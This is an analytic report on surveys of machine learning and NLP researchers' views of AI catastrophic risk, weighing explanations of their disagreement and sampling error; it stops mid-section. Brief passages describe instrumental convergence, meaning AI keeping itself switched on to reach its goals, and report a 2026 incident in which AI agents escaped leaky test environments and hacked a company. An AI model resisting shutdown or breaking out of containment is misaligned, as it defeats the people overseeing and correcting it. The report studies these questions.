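# Research area, seniority and region as predictors of AI risk views in surveys of machine learning and NLP researchers

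## The surveys, their questions and their respondents

Since 2016, several research groups have asked people who publish on artificial intelligence (AI) whether it could cause a catastrophe. Most of those asked work in machine learning, where systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Others work in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. Respondents disagree widely. Of the 2,704 who answered one such question in October 2023, 42% saw less than a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 38% saw a chance of 10% or more.

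The dispute is also public. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Only people who agree with a petition sign it, so it cannot show how common a view is among researchers, or whether that varies by research area, career stage or region. A survey can, if enough people answer and they all answer the same question. But each research team has contacted a different list of people, and most have asked a different question.

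### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has surveyed published AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using nearly the same questionnaire. It calls the series the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The team finds respondents through the author lists of leading publication venues, rather than by reputation, and individually emails those whose addresses it can find. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds together and compares them with the 2016 results.

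The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2016, only 259 people answered the question about when machines would match humans at every task. The response rate that year was somewhat higher than in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. In 2022, the team contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at either conference in 2021, because it was sharing the address list with another survey. Between 12 June and 3 August, 738 people responded (17% of those contacted), and 536 of them finished the survey.

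The 2023 round was almost four times as large. AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*), which brought the list to about 21,800 people who had published in 2022. The team found addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked after 1,607 messages bounced or failed. In total, 2,778 people answered at least one question, for a response rate of 15%, and 95% of them finished. Before the main mailing, the team had offered $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

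The broader recruitment in 2023 does not seem to have changed the population enough to spoil comparison with earlier years. Researchers with a paper at NeurIPS or ICML made up 58% of the 2023 sample, and Grace and colleagues found that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample.

Around one in ten of these respondents were women, and the median time respondents had spent in their area of AI was five years. Among the about 1,600 who forecast human-level AI and whose region of undergraduate study was known, 39% had studied in Asia, 31% in Europe and 26% in North America. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

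AI Impacts has described the results of the fourth round, run in 2024, as "coming soon". The 2023 round is the latest that Grace and colleagues analyse.

### The two ESPAI risk questions

The forecasts and one of the risk questions depend on the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to leave out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

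In the long-run impact question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and say how good or bad they expect its overall long-run effect on humanity to be by dividing 100% among five outcomes. The best is "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Between them are "on balance good", a roughly neutral outcome and "on balance bad". Even respondents who think HLMI is centuries away or will never come have to answer as if it arrives. Extinction is only an example, so respondents may also count other terrible outcomes as "extremely bad".

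The extinction question comes closer to the point. It has three versions, and AI Impacts assigned each respondent one of them at random:

- Half the sample (1,321 people in 2023) gave a probability for "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.
- A quarter (661) considered the same outcome when it results from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
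- The last quarter (655) had the general version with a deadline, "within the next 100 years".

None of the three assumes HLMI. The versions were assigned at random, so differences between the answers reflect wording and chance rather than the kind of person who answered. The design has caused confusion. About 95% of the whole sample answered one version or another, so a count of 655 answers from 2,778 respondents does not mean that three quarters of them refused the question.

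### Medians, means and the 2023 answers

Reports of these surveys usually give the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five researchers put the chance of extinction at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 19%. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to about 7% and the median would still be 5%.

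The median probability for "extremely bad" on the long-run impact question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

The best-known figure from the 2023 round comes from the same question, where 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%. Someone who answered 5% counts toward that figure but thinks a disaster of this kind quite unlikely, so it does not mean that 58% expect one.

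On the extinction question, the median was 5% for the general version, 10% for the version about losing control, and 5% for the version with the hundred-year limit. The first two medians exaggerate a small difference, since 47% of respondents gave at least 10% in the general version and 51% did in the control version. Answers cluster at round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents give at least 10%. On the long-run impact question in 2022, that share was 48%, just under half. Medians for groups of researchers have the same problem, so two groups can have medians of 5% and 10% when they differ by only a few people in every hundred.

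Respondents asked about extinction through a failure to control AI gave, if anything, higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general. This is odd, because the general case includes the narrower one and so must be at least as probable. Sampling error could account for some of the gap, since different people answered the two questions. Naming a mechanism may also make an outcome easier to imagine. A change in wording can produce differences of a few percentage points.

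### Surveys by other groups

Of the surveys run by different teams, the ESPAI and *Forecasting AI Progress* are the most alike in whom they asked and what they asked. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran the latter in 2019 and published it in 2022. They contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 (20%) took part. The survey asked about the outcomes of HLMI on the same five-step scale as the ESPAI. Grace and colleagues report its medians as 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 2% for "extremely bad". These add up to only 75% because medians for separate outcomes need not sum to 100%, even though each person's five answers do. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI rounds, which drew on the same two conferences, more than double the 2% in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

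The NLP Community Metasurvey (NLP Metasurvey), run by Julian Michael and colleagues in May and June 2022, asked people who publish at computational linguistics conferences whether they agreed with contested statements about their field. Participants did not have to give probabilities. The 327 participants made up about 5% of the target population of 6,323. One statement was that a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" is a "plausible" result of decisions by AI or machine learning systems this century. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

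The largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), was run by a team at University College London. The team collected 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication. The articles came from the artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language categories. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of the 165,226 authors, sent two reminders and offered no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. People started 7,595 questionnaires and completed 5,318, and the team analysed 4,260.

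This sampling method reaches people whom the ESPAI misses, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. A quarter of the respondents did not describe their job as mostly involving AI. Of those who named a country of work, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. Across the whole sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

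The risk question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher read the 3,718 written answers and sorted them into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. The most common were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Existential risk, meaning possible catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, came up in 3.4% of answers, or roughly 126.

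The 3% figure for existential risk depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted separately worries about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these categories cover up to 12% of the answers, depending on how many answers carry more than one of the labels. The team did combine its categories for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and found that nearly a quarter of answers mentioned at least one of them. Karanam, who did most of the coding, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an account of the survey for the research programme Responsible AI UK, that "the 3% figure doesn’t tell the full story" and that a larger group worried about controlling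 future AI. Karanam adds that few respondents said what kind of misuse they had in mind, so the malicious use category could include people afraid of terrorists with an engineered virus as well as people afraid of online fraud.

The surveys' published response rates are not directly comparable. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts every questionnaire begun. The 4,260 respondents in their analysis are 4.3% of the people emailed. The ESPAI's 15% is the share of people with working addresses who answered at least one question. Dividing completed questionnaires by all addresses emailed gives 13% for the 2023 ESPAI and 5% for the London survey. AI Impacts has also complained that the London team's choice of population was opaque and that about a fifth of completed surveys were missing from the analysis. The 2026 paper largely answers the first complaint by setting out the article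 categories, dates and random draw. On the second, the team says only that it kept completed surveys whose respondents had ticked the consent box.

| Survey | People contacted | Answers | Form of the risk question | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 ESPAI | Authors at two conferences | 259 on the timing of HLMI | Probabilities for five outcomes of HLMI | Median 5% for "extremely bad" |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 authors at the same two conferences | 524 (20%) | Probabilities for five outcomes of HLMI | Median 2% for "extremely bad" |
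| NLP Metasurvey, 2022 | Target population of 6,323 | 327 (5%) | Agree or disagree with a statement | 36% agree |
| 2022 ESPAI | Half the authors at two conferences | 738 (17%) | Probabilities for five outcomes of HLMI; extinction question | Median 5%, mean 14% for "extremely bad" |
| 2023 ESPAI | 18,459 authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | Probabilities for five outcomes of HLMI; extinction question | Median 5%, mean 9% for "extremely bad"; medians of 5% or 10% for extinction |
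| University College London, 2024 | 99,516 authors on arXiv | 4,260 analysed (4%) | Name the one thing that worries you most | 3% name existential risk |

### Why the headline figures cannot be ranked

The figures of 58%, 36% and 3% measure different things, so they can't be read as points on a single scale of concern. Among ESPAI respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome if HLMI arrives. Among NLP respondents, 36% were willing to call a certain kind of catastrophe plausible. Among the London respondents, 3% considered existential risk their greatest worry.

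One person can fall on different sides of these lines without being inconsistent. For example, a researcher might think HLMI would carry a 6% risk of extinction, doubt that it will come before 2100, and worry most about faked videos in elections. This researcher would be among the 58% in the 2023 ESPAI, and the London survey would count the answer under misinformation. The same researcher might well disagree with the NLP statement, because it concerns this century. Another person could agree with the NLP statement because of automated weapons systems but give human extinction almost no chance. The statement does not require human-level AI, and an all-out nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity and leave survivors.

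The word "plausible" adds to the problem because it sets no threshold of probability. One respondent may call any scenario without an obvious flaw plausible, even at odds of one in a thousand, while another may use the word only for things with a serious chance of happening. The 36% therefore reflects both what respondents believe about AI and how they use the word, and it cannot be converted into a probability.

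The 2023 ESPAI contains good evidence that the London result and the extinction estimates are compatible. AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Catastrophe from a powerful system with badly set goals ranked only seventh by the share who thought it deserved extreme concern. So respondents whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% or more also ranked misinformation first, much as the London respondents did. The same person can worry about both a small chance of an enormous harm and a near certainty of a moderate one, but people who can give only one answer will mostly choose the second.

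Headline figures on optimism include researchers who also see serious risks, because a question about the overall balance of benefits and risks cannot separate them from colleagues who see no danger. In the London survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% found good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

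Small changes in wording can change answers a great deal. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would outperform humans at all tasks and others when they would do so in all occupations. These are nearly the same event, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme example from Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing example odds for rare events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so their answers may vary less with wording, though nobody has shown by how much.

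The research teams also disagree about which question to ask. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the ESPAI treats researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, and that asking for the probability of extinction hides their uncertainty and excludes other ways of seeing risk. AI Impacts replies to critics of such forecasts that policy already rests on guesses about the future, so informed guesses are worth having, and that even rough ones refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried. Both arguments have merit. The open question better shows what concerns researchers, but it is nearly useless for learning how likely they think a catastrophe is. The choice of question can therefore determine the result of a comparison between groups. If NLP authors attend more to present harms than machine learning authors do, a question about the greatest worry will show a gap between the two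 fields even where both would give extinction the same probability.

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The nearest earlier figure is from the 2023 ESPAI, in which 35% of respondents said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. Opinion may well have shifted in those three years of rapid advances, but the difference between the two results does not measure that shift, because the 2023 question was about the speed of AI progress as a whole and did not include stopping as an option.

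## Competing explanations of the disagreement and what each predicts

People on both sides have tried to explain why colleagues with similar training reach such different conclusions. Some think the sceptics have never encountered the serious arguments, and some think the worried researchers misunderstand the technology. Others attribute the disagreement to differences in careers, in expectations of how soon human-level AI will arrive, or in views on which harms deserve attention first. These are all claims about individuals, so testing one on survey data requires a second premise linking the supposed cause to research area, seniority or region. That premise is often weaker than the original claim.

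### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

The exposure explanation is that many researchers doubt the risk because they do not know the case for it. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found the least concern among those least familiar with safety concepts. Field concluded that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement with its premises". The paper quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. Yampolskiy says that most AI researchers are experts in one branch, such as computer vision, which does not make them experts in AI safety, just as "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert".

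Instrumental convergence illustrates why familiarity with arguments about AI risk might affect researchers' views. It is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because a system can't achieve its goal while it is off. Researchers unfamiliar with this idea may assume that people could simply turn off an AI that misbehaves, while those who know it can still reject it but need a reason to do so.

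However, knowing the arguments does not always produce concern. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural network methods behind today's AI, read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of advanced AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalls that he understood the arguments but still believed the field was on a good course.

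A longer exercise also changed few minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks in 2023 in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics read background material and debated one another. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, even though each side could summarise the other's arguments well. This is evidence against the idea that more reading would bring agreement. It is weaker evidence about AI researchers, because nine of the sceptics were superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) and the institute had recruited both groups for their strong disagreement, whereas arguments may have more effect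 on people without settled opinions.

If exposure is the cause, concern should be highest among people who work on AI safety, whose job requires them to know the literature, and lower in specialties far from it. The prediction for seniority is unclear. Senior researchers have had more time to encounter the arguments, but much of the publicity is recent, so junior researchers may have encountered them as students. Exposure can explain regional differences only if the arguments spread unevenly. Karanam describes the language of existential risk as growing out of a niche Silicon Valley ideology. If so, researchers educated in North America probably encountered it earlier than those educated in Asia, and should be more concerned.

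### Understanding of the technology

The technical-knowledge explanation holds the opposite, that the people who understand AI systems best can see that the fears are misplaced. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped human control, including one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed bad engineering. "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do," he said, adding that the closed test environments meant to contain them were leaky.

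LeCun gave more general reasons at a press event in Seoul, according to a Korean news site's report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He argued that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated, and that it does not understand the physical world well enough to control humanity. He also said that developers can adjust language models so that they do not give dangerous answers, and that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no machine with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and take over.

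This explanation depends mostly on the claim that progress will be gradual. The extinction question is about future systems, and the limits of current ones are weak evidence about those. If progress is slow enough for people to notice problems and correct them, more capable systems need not bring a loss of control. But whether it will be that slow is a forecast, and people who understand neural networks equally well can disagree about it. Hinton and Bengio, whose technical credentials match LeCun's, are both deeply concerned. So is Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A few famous researchers are too small a sample to show how knowledge affects concern on average, but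 their disagreement does show that technical knowledge alone does not determine a person's view.

Many researchers at least agree with LeCun that misunderstanding contributes to fear of AI. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% chose one of the two strongest answers, "to a large extent" (44%) or "almost entirely" (11%). Another 29% said "somewhat", and 17% said "not much" or "hardly at all". In 2022, 59% chose one of the two strongest answers.

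The question did not specify whose concerns it meant, and Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public. The London survey gives this some support, since in Karanam's coding 5.4% of answers to the question about the greatest worry mentioned the public's misunderstanding of AI and 5.1% mentioned hype, both larger shares than mentioned existential risk. A researcher can also believe that most people fear the wrong thing, such as a robot that becomes conscious and turns on its makers, and still give extinction a 10% chance. The 55% therefore shows that researchers widely accept misunderstanding as a cause of concern about AI, but not that they would explain their colleagues' views the same way or that they would be right to do so.

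If the explanation holds among researchers, concern should fall as knowledge rises. Years in the field and citations are rough measures of knowledge, so senior researchers should be less concerned than junior ones. People who build AI systems should be less concerned than people who mainly study the risks, and Field did find that safety researchers were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. Region should make no difference unless universities in one part of the world teach the subject better. LeCun's version rests on the claim that current systems model the physical world poorly. Researchers in robotics and computer vision run into that limit more often than language researchers do, so they should be less concerned.

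### Careers and self-image

Bengio suspects that psychology contributes to the disagreement, and offers personal experience as an example. Bengio had built a career and an identity on the belief that AI research does good, and taking the risk seriously meant asking whether that work might contribute to something terrible. Bengio writes that "human nature will lead us towards brushing aside these thoughts" or towards reassuring arguments. Even researchers who sincerely want the truth may scrutinize a disturbing argument much more than a comforting one.

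Bengio allows that self-serving bias can affect both sides, and sceptics accuse those who warn about AI risk of it. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning the agenda of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has come to focus heavily on AI risk. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), estimates that people who predict doom have raised perhaps a billion dollars, and argues that each new warning also brings the leading AI companies more investment. LeCun, however, considers the same warnings terrible marketing for the industry.

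The self-interest explanation can be tested only if its proponents specify in advance who gains from which view. As long as critics disagree about whether fear of AI helps or hurts AI companies, self-interest can explain any answer an employee gives. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post that Marcus reproduces. Proponents could attribute this estimate to Hubinger's standing, which they could say depends on AI safety being important. If he had answered 0%, they could have attributed that to Anthropic's interest in selling AI. The same problem arises with LeCun, who has founded an AI company, AMI Labs.

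The simplest explanation of this kind predicts less concern among people who make AI more capable and more among those who work on making it safe. It also predicts less concern among senior researchers, who have spent longer in the field. Bengio's argument is about self-image, which a long career strengthens, so this prediction holds even though a professor with a permanent post may have less money at stake than a student looking for a first job. The explanation makes no clear prediction about region, because where someone took a first degree is a poor guide to what they now stand to lose.

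### How soon human-level AI will arrive

Bengio's change of mind also fits the timelines explanation. For years he thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. This gave him two reasons not to worry: society would enjoy the benefits of AI long before any danger arose, and nobody could yet design safety measures for machines of an unknown kind. Reading Russell's book did not change his view. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, he revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, and neither reason was convincing anymore.

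The Forecasting Research Institute's results suggest that the date when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future may matter more than the date when human-level AI arrives. Its sceptical and worried groups both thought it very likely that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. But the median date for displacement was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the worried. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a group of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years and the worried gave 40%, a small gap compared with their gap on risk by 2100. Important differences in expected timing can therefore be absent from forecasts of HLMI. A researcher might expect HLMI in 2040 and think that people will stay in charge for centuries afterwards.

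In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years sooner than everyone else. Forecasts from researchers who had published at the two original conferences and from those at the newly added venues differed by only about three months. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference by time in the field or citation count, but the groups they compared had only 36 to 65 people each. If researchers who expect HLMI sooner are more concerned about risk, as the timelines explanation holds, then those who studied in Asia should be more concerned, and there should be no gap by seniority or between the two sets of venues. Whether the explanation predicts a gap between machine learning and NLP researchers depends on how soon each field expects human-level AI.

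The long-run impact question assumes that HLMI will be built, so expecting it late should lower risk estimates mainly on questions with a deadline, such as the extinction question limited to the next 100 years or the NLP Metasurvey's statement about a catastrophe this century. Researchers with early and late timelines could still differ somewhat on the long-run question, because those who expect HLMI soon may also think too little time is left to make it safe.

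### Which harms deserve attention

Some researchers object to the subject of the questions more than to any particular answer. After the 2023 ESPAI results came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted two of them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. Dietterich said that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and focus on how much to worry, when researchers should be carefully analysing each risk and setting policy to reduce it. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. Van Erven called the scenarios vague and hyped, and said such notions serve as a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from "mundane but much more urgent issues".

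Katja Grace, who leads the research at AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Grace thinks the different worries together make a general case for caution. This only partly answers van Erven, because politicians and journalists have limited attention, and a headline about extinction takes up some of it.

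In its pure form, the priorities explanation claims only that researchers with similar estimates of the danger choose to attend to different harms. The two objections involve more than priorities. Dietterich also said that not every AI researcher assumes anyone will ever build HLMI, which is a disagreement about what will happen. Van Erven complained that the survey named no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction, and someone who cannot see a mechanism will probably give extinction a low probability.

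There is some evidence against explaining the disagreement purely by values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made about AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, covering existential risk, jobs and social relationships. They differed mainly over causes and forecasts, and much less over moral values. Podcast guests are more prominent and more practised in debate than most researchers, so their arguments may not be typical. But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project also seem to have shared their opponents' sense of what matters, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

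If the disagreement comes from different priorities, people who study bias, privacy or fairness should rarely name existential risk as their greatest worry, yet give it about the same probability as everyone else. Responses to the NLP Metasurvey's statement may reflect both priorities and probability estimates, since a respondent who thinks talk of catastrophe is a distraction may disagree with it for that reason. The ESPAI is poorly suited to testing the prediction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts does not recruit from the main conferences on AI and ethics, so the survey misses many of the people the prediction most clearly applies to. The explanation has no clear implication for seniority or region.

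### Whether there is a split to explain

Grace and colleagues consider their survey answers similar enough across regions, and between academia and industry, to be robust evidence that most AI researchers see a non-trivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. They also found that seniority had little effect. On this interpretation, researchers' views differ little by background, although the team reports exceptions by region and by how much people had thought about the subject.

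The wide spread of answers in 2023 needs an explanation even if every region and age group splits in the same proportions. Exposure to the arguments could be the whole cause if each group contained the same share of people who know them. Researchers educated in Asia may have heard less about existential risk, which would lower their estimates, while expecting HLMI sooner, which would raise them. If these effects cancelled out, the survey would show no gap by region even though both affected their answers.

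### The predictions compared

The table sets out what each explanation predicts and marks in brackets where another explanation predicts the same pattern.

| Explanation | Research area | Seniority | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Safety researchers more concerned than those who build AI systems (same as technical knowledge and interest) | No clear prediction | More concern among those educated in North America than in Asia |
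| Technical knowledge | Safety researchers more concerned than those who build AI systems (same as exposure and interest) | Senior researchers less concerned (same as interest) | No difference (same as little split) |
| Interest | Safety researchers more concerned than those who build AI systems (same as exposure and technical knowledge) | Senior researchers less concerned (same as technical knowledge) | No clear prediction |
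| Timelines | No difference between the ESPAI's original and added venues (same as little split) | No difference (same as little split) | More concern among those educated in Asia, mainly on questions with a deadline |
| Priorities | Ethics researchers name existential risk less often but give similar probabilities | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Little split by background | No large difference | No large difference (same as timelines) | No large difference (same as technical knowledge) |

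A gap between safety researchers and everyone else would be the least informative result, because three explanations predict it. If senior researchers were less concerned, LeCun could attribute this to their knowledge and Bengio to their investment in the field. Distinguishing these explanations would require a survey that compares people with equal experience but different stakes in the field, such as professors with and without shares in an AI company.

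Region distinguishes the explanations better. More concern among researchers educated in Asia would favour the timelines explanation, while more concern among those educated in North America would favour the exposure explanation. But the exposure prediction assumes that the arguments spread first in North America, so a failed prediction might mean only that this assumption was wrong.

### When the view causes the trait

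All five explanations assume that something about researchers shapes their risk views, but the influence can also run the other way. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility about their question on how much prior thought respondents had given the subject. They write that thinking about a subject presumably improves predictions, but that "people who think a lot may do so because they are concerned".

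Career choice can produce the same effect on a large scale. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried about catastrophe, and that a quarter of the worried researchers and 2% of the others move into AI safety. The safety field then has 50 worried members and 16 others, so 76% of it is worried, compared with 16% of the researchers who stayed. A survey would find a gap of 60 percentage points between research areas even though nobody had changed their mind.

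Every explanation has a reversed version of this kind:

- **Exposure:** worried people read the safety literature because they are worried.
- **Technical knowledge:** people who see no danger carry on building systems and become expert at it, while the worried spend their time on other questions.
- **Interest:** researchers who fear AI avoid jobs that advance it, which leaves the unworried in those jobs.
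- **Timelines:** a frightened person may pay more attention to signs of rapid progress.
- **Priorities:** someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has good reason to work on bias instead.

Bengio's history shows how hard it is to tell whether reading about AI safety raises concern or concern leads people to read. By his account, he grew more concerned over the winter and spring of 2023 as language models improved, then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. Surveys taken before and after would have shown his knowledge and concern rising together, as the exposure explanation predicts. But new AI systems started the change, and his reading was partly a result of his concern and partly a cause of more.

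Reverse causation is most likely for research area, which people choose and can change. Risk views cannot affect seniority measured by PhD start year, but they can affect which senior researchers a survey reaches, because those who stop publishing out of concern drop off the conference lists. Reverse causation is even less likely for the region of a first degree, which the ESPAI uses, because most people choose a university before they have any professional opinion about AI. The NLP Metasurvey instead records where people live, and a worried researcher may well move to London or San Francisco for a job in AI safety.

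## How large a difference between groups must be to count as evidence

Even if region, research area and career stage were unrelated to views on AI risk, a survey would show some gap between any two groups, because it samples only part of each. A gap supports an explanation only if it is larger than chance would usually produce and no other difference between the groups accounts for it.

### Sampling error

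Suppose that a share p of a random sample of n people gives a certain answer. The standard error measures how much that share would typically vary from one sample to another:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For the difference between two groups with no members in common, it is:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

In about 95% of samples, the observed difference lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true difference, a distance called the margin of error. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds this margin, because chance alone would produce such a large difference less than one time in twenty.

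If about half the people in a group of 400 and a group of 600 put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(0.25/400 + 0.25/600), or about 3.2 percentage points. The margin of error is about twice that, or 6 points, so shares of 53% and 45% would differ significantly. With two groups of 57, the standard error is √(0.25/57 + 0.25/57), or about 9.4 points, and the margin is about 18 points, so even shares of 58% and 42% would not differ significantly.

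Groups of 57 are realistic. When Grace and colleagues compared HLMI forecasts by citation count in the 2023 ESPAI, the four groups had between 53 and 63 members. The groups were this small in a survey of 2,778 people partly because each participant received only a random selection of the questions (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The team also looked up details such as citations only for a random sample of 369 respondents. If all 369 had answered a risk question, each quarter of that sample would have about 92 people, and the margin between two quarters would still be 14 points.

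The table gives margins for several comparisons, assuming shares near 50%, where the margin is largest. The margins would be only slightly smaller at 36%, the share who agreed with the catastrophe statement in the NLP Metasurvey.

| Comparison | Group sizes | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the 2023 ESPAI respondents, long-run impact question | 1,352 and 1,352 | 4 points |
| First worked example | 400 and 600 | 6 points |
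| Studied in Asia or in North America, 2023 extinction question with the 100-year limit | About 255 and 170 | 10 points |
| Two halves of the NLP Metasurvey | 163 and 164 | 11 points |
| Two citation groups of the size in the 2023 ESPAI | 57 and 57 | 18 points |

The sizes in the third row are estimates that assume the people who received this version of the question had the same regional mix as those who forecast HLMI. The row matters because the timelines explanation predicts a gap between Asia and North America mainly on questions with a deadline, and the 2023 survey could easily miss a gap of 5 or 6 points there.

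A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two groups are alike if the groups are small. If the true shares in two populations are 55% and 45%, a survey with samples of 400 and 600 would find a significant difference about 88% of the time, but one with two samples of 57 would do so only about 19% of the time. It is more useful to ask which gaps the data rule out. If two groups of 57 differ by 4 points, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 22 points in the same direction to 14 points in the opposite direction.

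Charts can mislead in the opposite way, because two groups' error bars can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant. In the example with 400 and 600 people, the margins for the separate shares are about 5 and 4 points, so the error bars overlap if the gap is under 9 points, but a gap of 7 points is already significant.

All these margins cover chance alone. They leave out any bias from people who did not answer, which a larger sample does not cure.

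### What group medians hide

Because answers cluster at round numbers, comparing medians can exaggerate a small difference between groups or hide a large one. On the long-run impact question in 2023, about 20% of respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5% but less than 10%. The table shows three invented groups of 100 people. In each group, 20 people answer exactly 5%.

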